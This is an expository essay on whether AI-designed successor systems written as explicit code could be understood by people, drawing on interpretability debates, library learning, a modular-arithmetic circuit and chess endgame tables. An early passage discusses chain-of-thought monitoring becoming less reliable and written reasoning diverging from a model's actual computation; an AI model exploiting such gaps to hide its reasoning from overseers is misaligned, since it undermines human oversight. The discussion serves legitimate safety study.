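# Superhuman concepts and the legibility of AI-designed code

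## The question and the terms it needs

Legibility is the degree to which a person who studies a system can explain what its parts do and why the whole works, well enough to predict how it will behave in new cases. Software engineers want ordinary programs to be legible so that people can repair and extend them. Legibility also matters for AI safety, because if AI systems come to design their own successors, the people responsible will want to understand each new system before they run it. How much they can learn will depend partly on the form of the design.

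Today's leading AI systems are trained networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that an optimisation procedure found. A successor system, meaning one that an earlier AI system designed wholly or largely by itself, might instead be explicit code, a program of discrete instructions like those human engineers write. People could read every line of that code but might not understand it, because the design might rest on ideas that no person has yet had.

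### Why the question arises now

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with no human intervention. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports having reached that point, but both published figures in the autumn of 2026 on how much of their research AI systems now do.

On 6 September OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take an experienced human a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. People still set the priorities, and over the preceding six months more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents finished successfully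 had needed at least one human intervention.

Anthropic followed on 17 September with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which grades research work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that Anthropic's model Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it with full autonomy. Claude models also did the grading, so both the company and its model were assessing their own work. Anthropic went further in its amended share prospectus in November, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In it, the company says it has met a safety-policy threshold concerning AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic based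 that determination on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models.

Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck. So reading code is already the slow step, even when people chose what the software is for.

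These figures concern AI systems that write code to help build, train and test neural networks, not successors that are themselves explicit programs. OpenAI describes the aim of much of its research as getting an improvement into a core training run. Writing successors as explicit code would depart from current practice, and the question of how legible they would be arises only if a person or an AI system does this.

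### Trained networks and explicit code

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations. It takes in numbers that represent a text or an image. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the output to the next layer. Programmers write the code for these steps, but training sets the weights. It usually starts from random weights, measures how far the network's output is from the desired output, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats.

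In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the result as "grown more than designed". He writes that researchers can find small mechanisms inside such a network, much as neuroscientists find them in brains, but that "its overall action evades a description we can fully understand". A developer can print out any weight in the network and see, for example, that some internal quantity gets multiplied by 0.0173, but the weight doesn't show what that quantity stands for.

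"Explicit code" here means readable instructions that carry out the computation themselves. The programming language fixes the meaning of each instruction in advance. Programmers can test one part of a program alone, replace it, and check that the rest still works, and they can often trace a fault to a line. Trained networks don't divide into parts this way, and changing a few weights may alter the output on inputs that seem unrelated to one another. The boundary between the two is blurred, since a program may contain a table of a million numbers that an optimiser found, which effectively makes it a trained network.

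Many current models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning in words that people can read, before they answer. OpenAI monitors it to catch misbehaviour, but Pachocki reports that the company's ability to rely on this monitoring "is progressively diminishing", partly because newer models can do more without verbal reasoning. The written reasoning may also differ from the computation that happens in the weights. Explicit code closes that particular gap because the machine executes the text itself. That would matter a good deal to anyone who agrees with Anthropic's chief executive that how well people can look inside a model helps determine whether they lose control of it (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

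### Concept, abstraction, ontology

A concept is a reusable unit of knowledge that helps to solve tasks and that one person or system can pass on to another. A trick that works only once is not a concept, and neither is a skill that its owner cannot convey through words, examples or practice. A concept does not need a name. The researchers who extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself, used a similar definition, which let them look for concepts that no chess player had yet put into words.

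Most concepts are useful because they are abstractions, summaries that keep the information needed for some purpose and drop the rest. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, each with a position and a velocity, but its temperature is a single number. That number is enough to predict which way heat will flow when the air touches a cold window, but not where any one molecule will be a second later. So whether an abstraction is good depends on what its user wants to know.

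*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an undated essay on a University of Chicago website about existential risk, gives another example, from chess. The word "pawn" stands for a set of rules about how any object in that role may move, not for a particular piece of wood. A player who has the concept can ignore a piece's grain, size and varnish colour, and put the effort saved into the game.

An ontology is the whole set of concepts a person or system uses to describe the world. One person can have several. For example, a physicist may think in terms of quantum fields at work and chairs and cups at home. The essay distinguishes two ways to change one's mind. Learning that there is a dog called Fido adds a fact using existing concepts, whereas concluding that dogs don't exist, and that the category was an illusion, changes the concepts themselves. The essay's author expects the second kind of change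 to matter more for an AI system whose instructions refer to the old categories.

People usually discover one another's ontologies by talking. The essay points out that this requires an honest speaker, a language, and an ontology that both sides at least roughly share. If any of these is missing, an observer has to infer the concepts from behaviour, as dog owners do, or look for them inside the system. A successor written as explicit code would be unusually easy to inspect, but the reader would still have to work out which concepts the code expresses.

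### Three levels of understanding, in one sorting routine

A person can understand a program at three levels: its steps, what the whole computes, and why the method works. The following routine, called insertion sort, puts a list of n numbers into ascending order.

```
for i from 2 to n:
    item = list[i]
    j = i - 1
    while j >= 1 and list[j] > item:
        list[j+1] = list[j]
        j = j - 1
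    list[j+1] = item
```

The fifth line copies an entry one place to the right, and the sixth moves one place to the left. Anyone who has learned the notation can read all seven lines this way and carry them out by hand without noticing that the routine sorts the list. Starting from 5, 2, 4, 1, the list becomes 2, 5, 4, 1, then 2, 4, 5, 1, then 1, 2, 4, 5.

As a whole, the routine returns the same entries it was given, in ascending order. Both parts of that description are necessary, because a program that replaced every entry with zero would also return an ordered list. The description is an abstraction of the program. It omits the method, so it is equally true of dozens of other sorting routines, but it is all a programmer needs to use this one.

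The method works because, before each round of the outer loop, the entries to the left of position i are in order. This is true at the start because there is only one such entry. In each round, the routine sets aside the item at position i, moves the larger entries before it one place to the right, and puts the item in the gap. The item now sits after every entry that is no larger and before every entry that is, so the ordered portion has grown by one. After the last round, the whole list is in order. Computer scientists call a statement that is true before and after every round an invariant.

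The invariant does not appear in the seven lines, and neither does the inversion, a concept that explains how long the routine takes. Two entries form an inversion if the larger stands before the smaller. Each execution of the fifth line removes exactly one inversion and creates none, so the number of shifts equals the number of inversions in the original list. The list 5, 2, 4, 1 has five inversions, so the routine makes five shifts. A list already in order has no inversions, while a list of n entries in reverse order has n(n − 1)/2, or 499,500 for a thousand entries.

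These levels differ in what they let a reader predict. A reader who knows only the steps can find the result for a given list by working through them, which is practical for four entries but not for a thousand in reverse order. A reader who knows only what the whole program computes knows the result for every list, but can't predict what will happen when somebody alters the program. If a colleague changes the > in the fourth line to ≥, a reader who knows why the method works can say, without running anything, that the list will still come out in order, that equal entries will now swap places, and that a list full of equal entries will take far longer. The definition of legibility requires this ability to answer new questions.

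Understanding at the third level also comes in degrees. In 1959 the engineer Donald Shell published a faster variant of insertion sort, which first compares entries that are far apart and then narrows the gap in stages until it reaches one. It is easy to see why it gives the right answer, since the final stage is insertion sort itself, but much harder to see why it is fast. The speed depends on the choice of gaps. Marcin Ciura found one well-known choice, 1, 4, 10, 23, 57, 132, 301 and 701, through experiments he published in 2001, and he had no theory from which to derive those numbers. Programmers have used them since, in code that a first-year student can read.

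### Two claims

Much of the worry about AI-designed code comes down to two claims, which people often run together.

The claim about concepts is that stronger AI systems will use concepts that people lack. The literature often calls these concepts "alien", but "unfamiliar" is more neutral and leaves open whether people could learn them. Few writers apply the claim to all concepts. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that AI and human concepts will differ little for everyday perceptual concepts such as dogs and tables, but a great deal for theoretical and mathematical concepts and for those a system invents for a special purpose. The main rival view is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that very different minds tend to arrive at the same abstractions.

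The claim about form is that explicit code helps little when a design rests on unfamiliar concepts. On this view, a reader would understand every step of such a program, and might even verify what some of its parts compute, but still could not say why the whole works or what it would do in a new situation. The Chicago essay is about looking inside AI systems in general, so the claim about form extends its worry to explicit code, which ought to be the easiest case for the reader.

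Either claim could be true without the other. Stronger systems might use many unfamiliar concepts but write programs that people could learn them from, as students learn from a good textbook. Or a program might use only familiar concepts but be illegible because it is too long for anyone to hold enough of it in mind. The word "little" in the claim about form needs a point of comparison. The natural one is a trained network of equal ability, with the same readers, the same time to study, and the same new cases to predict. The answer might depend on whether people study for an afternoon or a generation.

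## What explicit code shows and what it leaves out

In the 2022 post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth discussed models made of logical rules, probabilities or causal links. A person can list the parts of such a model and follow its workings on paper, but Wentworth argued that these models look easy to understand mainly because their builders give the parts familiar names. If he is right, the same may be true of code, which most people would expect to understand sooner than a trained network of equal ability.

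### A model without its labels

Wentworth's example is a small model of a wet pavement. The season affects how often it rains and how often somebody runs the sprinkler. Either one makes the pavement wet, which makes it slippery. Textbooks draw such a model as labelled boxes joined by arrows, and most readers can follow it easily. But the machine that runs the model doesn't use the labels, so replacing them all with random strings would not change the model's answers.

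A simplified version with invented numbers, which leaves out the season, shows what the reader loses. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, the sprinkler runs on 30% of days regardless of rain, and the pavement is wet whenever either happens. The pavement is then wet on 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44% of days. When it is wet, the probability of rain is 0.2/0.44, or about 45%. If we then learn that the sprinkler ran, that explains the water, and the probability of rain falls back to 20%.

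If we rename rain "qx7", the sprinkler "m2f" and the wet pavement "k90", every number stays the same. The reader can still work out that observing k90 raises the probability of qx7 from 20% to 45%, and that learning of m2f as well brings it back down. But the reader can no longer tell that qx7 means rain, and so can't use the result to decide whether to take an umbrella. As Wentworth points out, the same mathematics could describe how exercise and room temperature affect somebody's sleep.

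For Wentworth, interpreting a model means connecting the quantities inside it to things outside it. On that view, working out that an unlabelled box stands for rain is the same kind of task as working out that part of a trained network responds to trees. Even when a box is labelled "tree", somebody still has to check that it tracks trees. Wentworth even suggests that people are lucky that trained networks are ahead of the alternatives, since nobody looks at a page of bare weights and thinks they understand it.

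In the comments under his post, he extended the point to ordinary software. Programmers often find that a variable no longer holds what its name suggests, and he regards many common bugs as cases of this. For example, a variable named `total_price` might have included tax until somebody changed the line that fills it, and anyone who trusts the name will assume it still does. He added that, for a system of the same size, the problem is much worse when a machine generates the parts.

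Reverse engineers have long worked with code that has no labels. When a compiler turns a C program into machine instructions, the programmer can have it discard the names and the descriptions of how the data are laid out. Slowinska, Stancescu and Bos (2011), in *Howard*, report that even the most advanced tools of the time were weak at recovering data structures from such "stripped" programs. Their own tool, Howard, infers the layout of a program's data from how the program uses memory as it runs, and it was significantly more accurate than earlier methods. Analysts can therefore recover part of what the labels conveyed, but they have the advantage of already knowing the arrays and records that C programmers use, so they need only find out which ones are present. They would not have that advantage with a designer who used unfamiliar concepts.

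### Structure and size

Several people replied to Wentworth that explicit models have advantages besides names. The simplest is that they may need fewer parts. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, compared a trained network that needs N unlabelled numbers to solve a problem with an explicit model that needs only M. If N is 5,000 and M is 5, the explicit model is obviously easier to understand. If N is a quadrillion and M is a trillion, the explicit model is still easier in some technical sense, but nobody understands either. Byrnes agreed with the substance of Wentworth's post but thought its title went too far.

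Structure may also help by limiting what a system can compute. A model like the wet pavement one is called a Bayesian network, and a known procedure combines its local rules into an answer. A trained network has no such restriction, so a reader has to consider many more possibilities. One commenter imagined researchers discovering that a trained network was running this procedure on a large Bayesian network. The researchers would consider this great progress even if they couldn't say what most of the boxes stood for, and anyone who builds the Bayesian network directly starts with that knowledge. Wentworth partly agreed, but noted that the comparison includes the procedure, and that a Bayesian network alone is a circuit much like a neural network.

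Other commenters distinguished knowing how a model's parts combine from knowing what they stand for. A reader of the renamed pavement model still knows how its parts combine, which is enough to predict the output for any input.

An example from the same discussion shows that a reader can have one kind of knowledge without the other. A programmer writes a tree detector that looks for green pixels. A reader of the code can predict that it will miss bare trees in winter, so one commenter called it interpretable, though unreliable. Wentworth replied that it is not interpretable as a tree detector, because what it computes does not track trees. They were using "interpretable" differently. If legibility means that a reader can predict what the code will do in new cases, the green-pixel program is very legible, and this lets the reader see that it is unreliable.

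Some large systems are readable. A researcher in probabilistic programming, which expresses statistical models as programs, gave as examples the Unity game engine, Pixar's image-rendering software RenderMan and the GLEAMviz epidemic simulator. Perhaps no single person understands any of them completely, yet engineers repair and extend them. These examples show that size alone does not make code unreadable. They are weaker evidence about successor systems, because people wrote this software using concepts their colleagues already had, and divided it so that teams could work on separate parts.

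Byrnes replied that such programs model only a slice of the world. A general AI system would need to represent that tyres are usually black, which clothes are rude to wear to which dinners, and when a particular inequality is worth trying in a proof. He expected any model of all this to have millions, billions or trillions of unnamed parts set by a learning process. In November 2024, he compared an image classifier with 100 million weights to one written as 5 million lines of Python with a million nonsense variable names. He judged the Python only slightly less baffling. KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015) made a similar point about linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. With thousands or millions of overlapping inputs, a feature that ought to count in favour of a prediction can end up with a negative weight, so it is not clear that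 such a model is easier to interpret than a deep network.

The other participant in the 2024 exchange answered that because Python has a discrete structure, people can prove things about it more easily than about weights, and can rewrite it into a clearer program that provably does the same thing. Byrnes doubted that proofs could cover what an AI system would do in the real world, which no formal system fully describes, and he expected the rewritten program to be clearer but still inscrutable. None of these claims is based on measurement. One commenter under the original post imagined a gap of 1,000 units between current understanding and the level needed to trust a large model with critical decisions, and guessed that converting the model into a fully labelled Bayesian network would close one to five of those units.

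As Byrnes also pointed out, only the learned content of today's AI systems is opaque, since people wrote the code that trains and runs them. An AI system could write its successor as a few thousand clear lines of code that learn similarly opaque content, and readers would be little better off than they are today. Explicit code makes a much bigger difference if the designer writes the knowledge itself as code.

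### Two programs for one sum

Even a five-line program with every symbol defined can baffle a reader who lacks one idea. Both programs below add two whole numbers modulo 7, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 7. People do the same when they work out that nine days after a Sunday is a Tuesday.

```
add_by_remainder(a, b):
    return (a + b) mod 7

add_by_cosine(a, b):
    w = 2π / 7
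    x = cos(w·a)·cos(w·b) − sin(w·a)·sin(w·b)
    y = sin(w·a)·cos(w·b) + cos(w·a)·sin(w·b)
    return the c from 0 to 6 that gives the largest x·cos(w·c) + y·sin(w·c)
```

For a = 5 and b = 4, the remainder program adds them to get 9 and returns 2. The cosine program computes x ≈ −0.22 and y ≈ 0.97, then scores each possible answer.

| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
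| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The largest score belongs to c = 2, so this program also returns 2. Anyone with a calculator can carry out its steps, and a reader can try all 49 pairs of numbers from 0 to 6 to confirm that the two programs always agree. The reader would then know what the program computes, but not why cosines have anything to do with remainders. If 7 changed to 12, the reader would have to start testing again.

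The code leaves out the idea of rotation. The numbers 0 to 6 can be seen as seven evenly spaced marks on a dial, with a pointer that starts at 0. Adding 5 turns the pointer through five sevenths of a full circle, and adding 4 turns it four sevenths further. The pointer has then gone two sevenths past a full circle, so it rests on 2. The formulas for x and y are the standard rules for the cosine and sine of a sum of two angles, so x and y are the coordinates of the pointer's tip after both turns. The score for c is cos(w(a + b − c)), which measures how closely the pointer lines up with mark c. It equals 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of 7, which makes c the answer. The marks on either side of the answer are one seventh of a turn away, so both score cos(2π/7), or about 0.62.

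A reader who understands this idea can predict what modified versions of the program will do without running them. Replacing 7 with 12 everywhere is harmless, because it only gives the dial twelve marks. Doubling w in the original program is also harmless. Each step then covers two marks, but the seven numbers still land on different marks because 2 and 7 have no common factor. Doubling w in the twelve-mark version breaks it, because numbers six apart, such as 0 and 6, land on the same mark, so every correct answer ties with a wrong one.

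No human programmer would add small numbers this way, but Neel Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that a small one-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, had learned to add modulo 113 like this. Nobody had programmed it to use angles. It turned the pointer at five different speeds at once and added the scores. Using several speeds helps because, with 113 marks, a single dial gives the best wrong answer a score only about 0.0015 below the right one, whereas no wrong answer comes close on all five dials together. The researchers checked their explanation by deleting the parts of the network's internal signals that corresponded to these five speeds, which ruined its answers. Deleting the rest did little harm.

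Their success depended on trigonometry that mathematicians have known for centuries. A commenter under Wentworth's post had described how a reader might recognise a familiar piece of mathematics inside a model without knowing what its symbols stand for, and replace it with a standard routine, as programmers do when they review one another's code. This works only if the reader has seen the mathematics before.

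In the 2024 exchange, Byrnes's opponent cited a trained network that does modular arithmetic this way as evidence for explicit code, because people find its method harder to follow than the obvious program, even when it is transcribed into Python. Byrnes replied that the example is unusual because the obvious program has no unnamed parameters, and he did not believe any program could handle a real-world task without them. Both points seem right, but neither person mentioned that rotation, like the invariant of insertion sort, appears nowhere in the code that depends on it. Renaming x and y to `pointer_x` and `pointer_y` would help, but only a programmer who already had the idea of rotation would choose those names.

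### How a designer's concepts enter the code

Programmers often put a new concept into code by writing a helper, a named piece of code that other parts of a program can call. Library learning systems write helpers automatically. A well-known early example is DreamCoder (Ellis and colleagues, 2021), which alternated between writing programs to solve tasks and searching its solutions for common structure, which it turned into helpers for later tasks. Starting from basic operations, it rediscovered standard tools of functional programming and expressed physical laws, including Newton's, in vector algebra it had built from those operations. People already had these abstractions, though people had also chosen the system's tasks and starting operations.

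Library learning usually scores a helper by description length, the number of symbols needed to write something down given the definitions the reader already has. Suppose a 10-symbol fragment occurs six times in a set of programs, taking 60 symbols in total. Defining a helper takes 11 symbols, 10 for the fragment and one for its name. If each call takes 2 symbols, the definition and six calls take 23 symbols. With only one use, the definition and call would take 13 symbols instead of 10, so the helper saves symbols only if it is used at least twice.

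The shorter code is clearer only to readers who know the helper, who can understand the 12 symbols of calls at a glance. Other readers still have to work out what the 10 symbols do and why anyone would want them together. The gap widens when helpers call other helpers. If each definition contains three calls to helpers one level down, a single call at the top of ten levels stands for 3¹⁰ = 59,049 fragments at the bottom. A reader who studies the definitions in order may have to learn only ten of them instead of reading every fragment. The designer's unfamiliar concepts make the program hard to read, but learning them is the only practical way to read it.

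Recent systems use a more detailed version of this count. *ReLay* (2026) describes a system that translates between analogue chip layouts and programs. The system weighs the tokens that a helper saves at each use against the tokens that its calls and definition take up, plus two tokens for every program that imports it. If the six uses in the example came from six programs, the imports would add 12 symbols, bringing the total to 35, compared with the original 60. The system's search for helpers begins with very general patterns with empty slots. It then either leaves a slot open as a parameter or fills it with a value that at least three programs share in that position.

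*ReLay* also sets two limits for readability. A helper can take at most eight parameters, and at least three programs from three independent design groups must use it, so that the library records shared practice. The second limit is a sensible way to keep a library familiar, but it admits only concepts that several groups already use in some form. An AI system's own invention, however useful, would fail the test until others had adopted it. Following the rule strictly would therefore keep the library legible but lose whatever unfamiliar concepts might have added.

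Even without such limits, different sets of concepts can tie for the shortest description. For example, a helper for the four tiny programs ABX, ABY, ACX and ADY could fix some positions and leave the others open. Fixing only A fits all four programs and covers one symbol in each, for a total of four. Fixing A and B fits two programs and covers two symbols in each, which is also four. Fixing A and X gives the same total. Three designers could each choose a different helper, all equally good by this measure, and each would then think about the programs in slightly different terms.

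Finding the best helper can also be very hard. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) proves that the task is NP-complete even when, as here, programs are flat strings of symbols and a helper can only fix certain positions. This means that no known method is sure to find the best helper quickly in every large case. The difficulty comes from having to choose which positions to fix and which programs to cover at the same time, and the nested parts of real programs make it harder. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (2026) notes that a library-learning tool called Stitch does guarantee that the abstractions it finds are optimal. Stitch compares programs only as written, whereas other tools can use equations to recognize that two different-looking fragments are equivalent. The concepts in a machine-made library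 may therefore depend partly on the search method its designer used.

Automatic tools of this kind give their helpers arbitrary names, so Wentworth's problem remains. LILO, which Gabriel Grand and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an attempt to solve it. Stitch found the helpers, and a language model wrote a readable name and short description for each one, based on examples of its use. The researchers reported that this made the library easier for people to read. It also helped the system solve more tasks, because the language model that wrote new programs could make better use of helpers with sensible names. Wentworth is right that labels don't help a computer run a finished program, but LILO's results suggest that they are a good deal of help to a machine writing new ones.

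A name inferred from examples can still be wrong in cases that the examples leave out. Consider this helper:

```
f(list):
    best = 0
    for each item in list:
        if item > best: best = item
    return best
```

A helper named "maximum" can return the correct result for every example that contains a positive number, yet return 0 for the list −3, −1. A careful reader would catch this in a five-line helper, but readers rely on names so that they don't have to read the code. The risk of missing such errors grows as AI systems get better at writing plausible names.

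Library learning also collects only the fragments that recur, and the concept that makes a program work may not be one of them. The cosine program, for instance, uses rotation only once. A library could therefore contain every concept that a designer reused and still omit the reason the design succeeds.

### The alien computer

In 2024 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who works on the theory of minds, published a parable in which explorers find a working computer in the ruins of an alien civilisation. They can watch every memory cell switch between charged and uncharged, and they can see that the patterns are complex and orderly. But they lack the concept behind the patterns, because the program uses a data structure that no human has thought of. Benson-Tilsen asks what the explorers should do to understand it.

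To make the difficulty concrete, Benson-Tilsen imagines an investigator who has never heard of a hash table and has to discover the idea from memory alone. A hash table is a way of storing entries so that a program can find any one of them without searching through all the rest. It has a row of numbered slots, and a formula turns each entry's key into a slot number. The formula often includes a seed, a number that the computer picks afresh when the program starts. Suppose that the table has five slots, that the keys are 17, 25 and 38, and that the formula is

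slot = ((seed × key) mod 11) mod 5.

With a seed of 2, the keys 17, 25 and 38 go to slots 1, 1 and 0, so 17 and 25 share a slot. With a seed of 3, they go to slots 2, 4 and 4, so 25 and 38 share one. Someone observing the memory sees the same three numbers in different places after each restart, with different pairs sharing a slot. The table may also occupy a different region of memory each time. An expert on hash tables might recognise the pattern, but someone who had never come across the idea would not know what to look for.

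Benson-Tilsen suggests that the explorers stop studying the alien memory and write useful programs of their own. Anyone who writes enough programs will eventually need to find entries quickly in a large collection and may invent the hash table, after which the alien machine will start to make sense. In his view, someone who understands the structure should be able to rebuild it from scratch, adapt the idea to a new purpose, and explain it to someone else in a few paragraphs. A trained network that perfectly predicted the next state of the memory would not meet any of these requirements.

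The parable was aimed at people who hope to understand trained networks by studying their internal signals, and it applies less well to readers of explicit code. Benson-Tilsen himself writes that reading the code of an operating system is much better than watching its memory flicker. In the hash-table example, a single line of code contains the formula, which stays the same however the memory changes. A reader who also saw that the program uses the same formula to store an entry and to find it again would be close to understanding the idea. The cosine program is therefore a better example of what would remain difficult in explicit code. Its reader has the whole rule and can apply it to any case, but still needs a concept that the code does not supply.

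The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob says he agrees with about half of the parable, and he answers it in *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures* with the history of physics. As he describes it, nature was an alien machine whose rules people worked out mostly through ordinary research and only occasionally through a great insight. His main example is quantum mechanics. After Max Planck proposed in 1900 that energy comes in discrete amounts, physicists spent 25 years on a patchwork theory that agreed with many experiments but, by their own admission, made no sense. Werner Heisenberg then arranged some of its numbers into a matrix and found a better theory underneath. Vaintrob argues that rough ideas are useful because further testing corrects them, and that people who start from different rough ideas tend to end up with the same theory.

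Several readers suggested why physics might be an easy case. One argued that physicists have practically unlimited data, can run new experiments whenever they like, and can easily check an answer. Vaintrob replied that neural network researchers are even better off in these respects, although what they want to understand is messier. Another reader thought physics is easier because it is compositional, meaning that understanding the parts carries over to the whole. This is often not true in biology and economics. Scientists understand single neurons fairly well but not large groups of them, and two markets that economists understand separately can behave unexpectedly when they interact.

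Explicit code does well on the first of these points. A reader can run it on any input, change any line to see what happens, and repeat the experiment exactly. Whether it is compositional depends on the designer. Human programmers usually keep parts separate because they need to understand and repair them, but a designer that could hold the whole program in view at once would have less reason to. The cosine program is a small example, since the line for x seems to have no purpose until the reader connects it with the line for y and the scores.

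Benson-Tilsen objects that ordinary research is too slow, though he doesn't deny that it would work in the end. In the discussion under the parable, he said that a line of work might be among the best bets for solving a problem in 300 years but not in 30. His critics pointed out that slow groundwork can make the later insight possible. Darwin, for instance, started with concepts such as species and life cycles, which earlier naturalists had worked out without any idea of natural selection, and he would have had a much harder time starting with only individual birds.

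## Tests of whether people understand machine-made rules and programs

The explorers with the alien computer are fictional, but chess players have faced a similar problem since the 1970s. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with few enough pieces, and strong players have spent years trying to understand the results. Experiments have also measured what people learn from rules a machine has found.

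### Perfect play without concepts

An endgame table gives the result with best play, and a move that achieves it, for every possible position with a given set of pieces. A king and queen against a lone king have fewer than 40,000 possible positions, counting mirror images as one.

A computer builds the table backwards. It first marks every position in which Black is in checkmate. It then marks the positions from which White can reach one of these, which are wins in one move. Next it marks the positions in which Black must move and every legal move lets White win in one. Any position from which White can reach one of those is a win in two, and so on. When a pass through the list marks nothing new, White can't force a win from any unmarked position.

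Suppose White has a king on c5 and a queen on h7, and Black has a king on c8. (Players name each square by its column, a to h, and its row, 1 to 8.) White moves the king to c6, which leaves Black only two moves. The queen then mates on b7 if the black king goes to b8, or on d7 if it goes to d8. The computer has already marked the positions after both black moves as wins in one, so it records the starting position as a win in two, with the move "king to c6".

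This method is easy to understand and guarantees that every entry is correct, so a reader knows what the table computes and has a proof that it does so. But nothing connects the entries for similar positions, so a player who has read a thousand of them still has no rule for working out another.

The gap matters more as chess endgame tables grow, and each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by about sixty. Complete tables exist for up to seven pieces, which gives about 424 trillion positions, and the longest forced mate with seven pieces takes 549 moves. In 1991 Lewis Stiller found a position in which a king, rook and knight beat a king and two knights, but only after 262 perfect moves. The Dutch writer and chess player Tim Krabbé played through Stiller's long wins and concluded that a grandmaster understands them no better than a beginner does.

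Strong players also failed at much shorter wins. In 1977 Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented a table for king and queen against king and rook. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence who used chess endings to study how people and machines represent knowledge, describes it in *Human Window on the World* (1985) as a brute-force solution that covered all four million positions. *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, quotes Michie's account of two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, trying to win with the queen against the table's defence. Chess masters can ordinarily win this ending against any human opponent, but these two failed repeatedly. They wanted to know the main ideas behind the defence, and neither Thompson nor his program could explain them.

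But players can learn from a table by practising against it. The American grandmaster Walter Browne also failed at first to beat Thompson's program within the fifty moves the rules allow. He studied the ending, asked for a rematch and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

Other attempts were less successful. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) reports that the endgame scholar John Roycroft studied king and two bishops against king and knight but achieved only partial mastery. Many players had thought the knight's side could draw this ending, but the tables showed that the bishops generally win. The researchers then chose an ending they considered harder, king and two bishops against king and queen, and asked 13 grandmasters to divide one of its longest wins into phases. Three replied, and all three asked that their comments not be used publicly.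 Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity had awed the others, but those grandmasters may have had other reasons for not replying.

The English grandmaster John Nunn got more out of the endgame tables than most people did. In three books, on rook endings, pawnless endings and endings with bishops and knights, he selected instructive positions from the tables himself and explained them in terms his readers already knew. One useful kind is the mutual zugzwang, a position in which each side would do better if the other had to move. Composers had used this concept long before computers, but the tables made it possible to list every example in the smaller endings.

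### The human window

Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, argued that the intelligibility of machine-made information matters, as well as its accuracy and cost. He used the term "human window" for the range of programs that a person can both carry out and understand. A program can fall outside that range because it needs too much memory or calculation.

Van Emden and Vellino explain the idea with four ways of playing king and queen against king and rook, all of which could produce perfect play.

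| Program | Can a person carry it out? | Can a person see why it works? |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the move in a list of four million positions | Yes | No |
| Match the position to a rule that gives the move | Yes | Depends on the rules |
| Match the position to a subgoal, then search a few moves ahead | Yes | Yes |
| Search every line of play to the end | No | Yes |

A person could look up a move in a printed version of the list, as in a telephone directory, but would not learn the move's purpose. A full-search program needs little more than the rules of chess and the principle that what is good for one player is bad for the other. Anyone can check that it is correct, but nobody can hold enough moves in mind to use it. Subgoals such as "drive the enemy king to the edge of the board" make the calculation short enough for a person and give each move a purpose.

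Van Emden and Vellino also argue that efficiency favours programs in this middle ground. Beyond a certain point, a program needs far more memory to save a little calculation, or the reverse, so the most efficient way to play the ending on limited hardware would use rules or subgoals. This suggests that an AI system designing code under tight limits on memory and calculation would have some reason to use concepts. But they concede that any computer now on sale can store the whole table for this ending. And the most efficient way to group positions need not be one that a chess player would find natural.

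Michie cared about the window mainly because people have to supervise machines. His example was a hot-strip mill that the Dutch steel company Hoogovens automated in the 1970s. The rollers squeeze a hot slab into thin sheet, and their speeds must match closely or the line stops at great expense. Hoogovens kept human operators to override the computer if it seemed about to fail. The operators could not make sense of how the line behaved under computer control, so they were tempted to intervene when it was working well. Once they learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when the line needed them. Engineers understood the accurate mathematical models behind the control system, but the operators needed an account of it that they could use while the line was running. This is a single case, which van Emden and Vellino retell from a 1977 magazine article.

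### Michie's three criteria

In 1988 Michie proposed three standards for machine learning. A learner meets the weak standard if it uses data to make better predictions, and the strong standard if it also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. The ultra-strong standard also requires that people who study the learned rule do better at the task than people who study only the data (*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, 2020). A learner that produces readable code could therefore meet the strong standard without anyone understanding the code. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) values the ultra-strong standard because it can be tested on people, whereas a language model can write a persuasive explanation that does not reflect how it reached its conclusion.

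Most of these tests have used inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules from examples. The user supplies some basic facts, along with cases in which the target concept applies and cases in which it doesn't. The system searches for rules that cover all the former and none of the latter. Given facts about mothers and fathers, and examples of grandparents, it might produce this program:

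```
grandparent(X, Y) :- p1(X, Z), p1(Z, Y).
p1(X, Y) :- mother(X, Y).
p1(X, Y) :- father(X, Y).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma between conditions means "and", so the first line makes X a grandparent of Y if X is p1 of some Z and Z is p1 of Y. The system invented p1 as a helper, and a reader has to study the other two lines to see that it means "parent".

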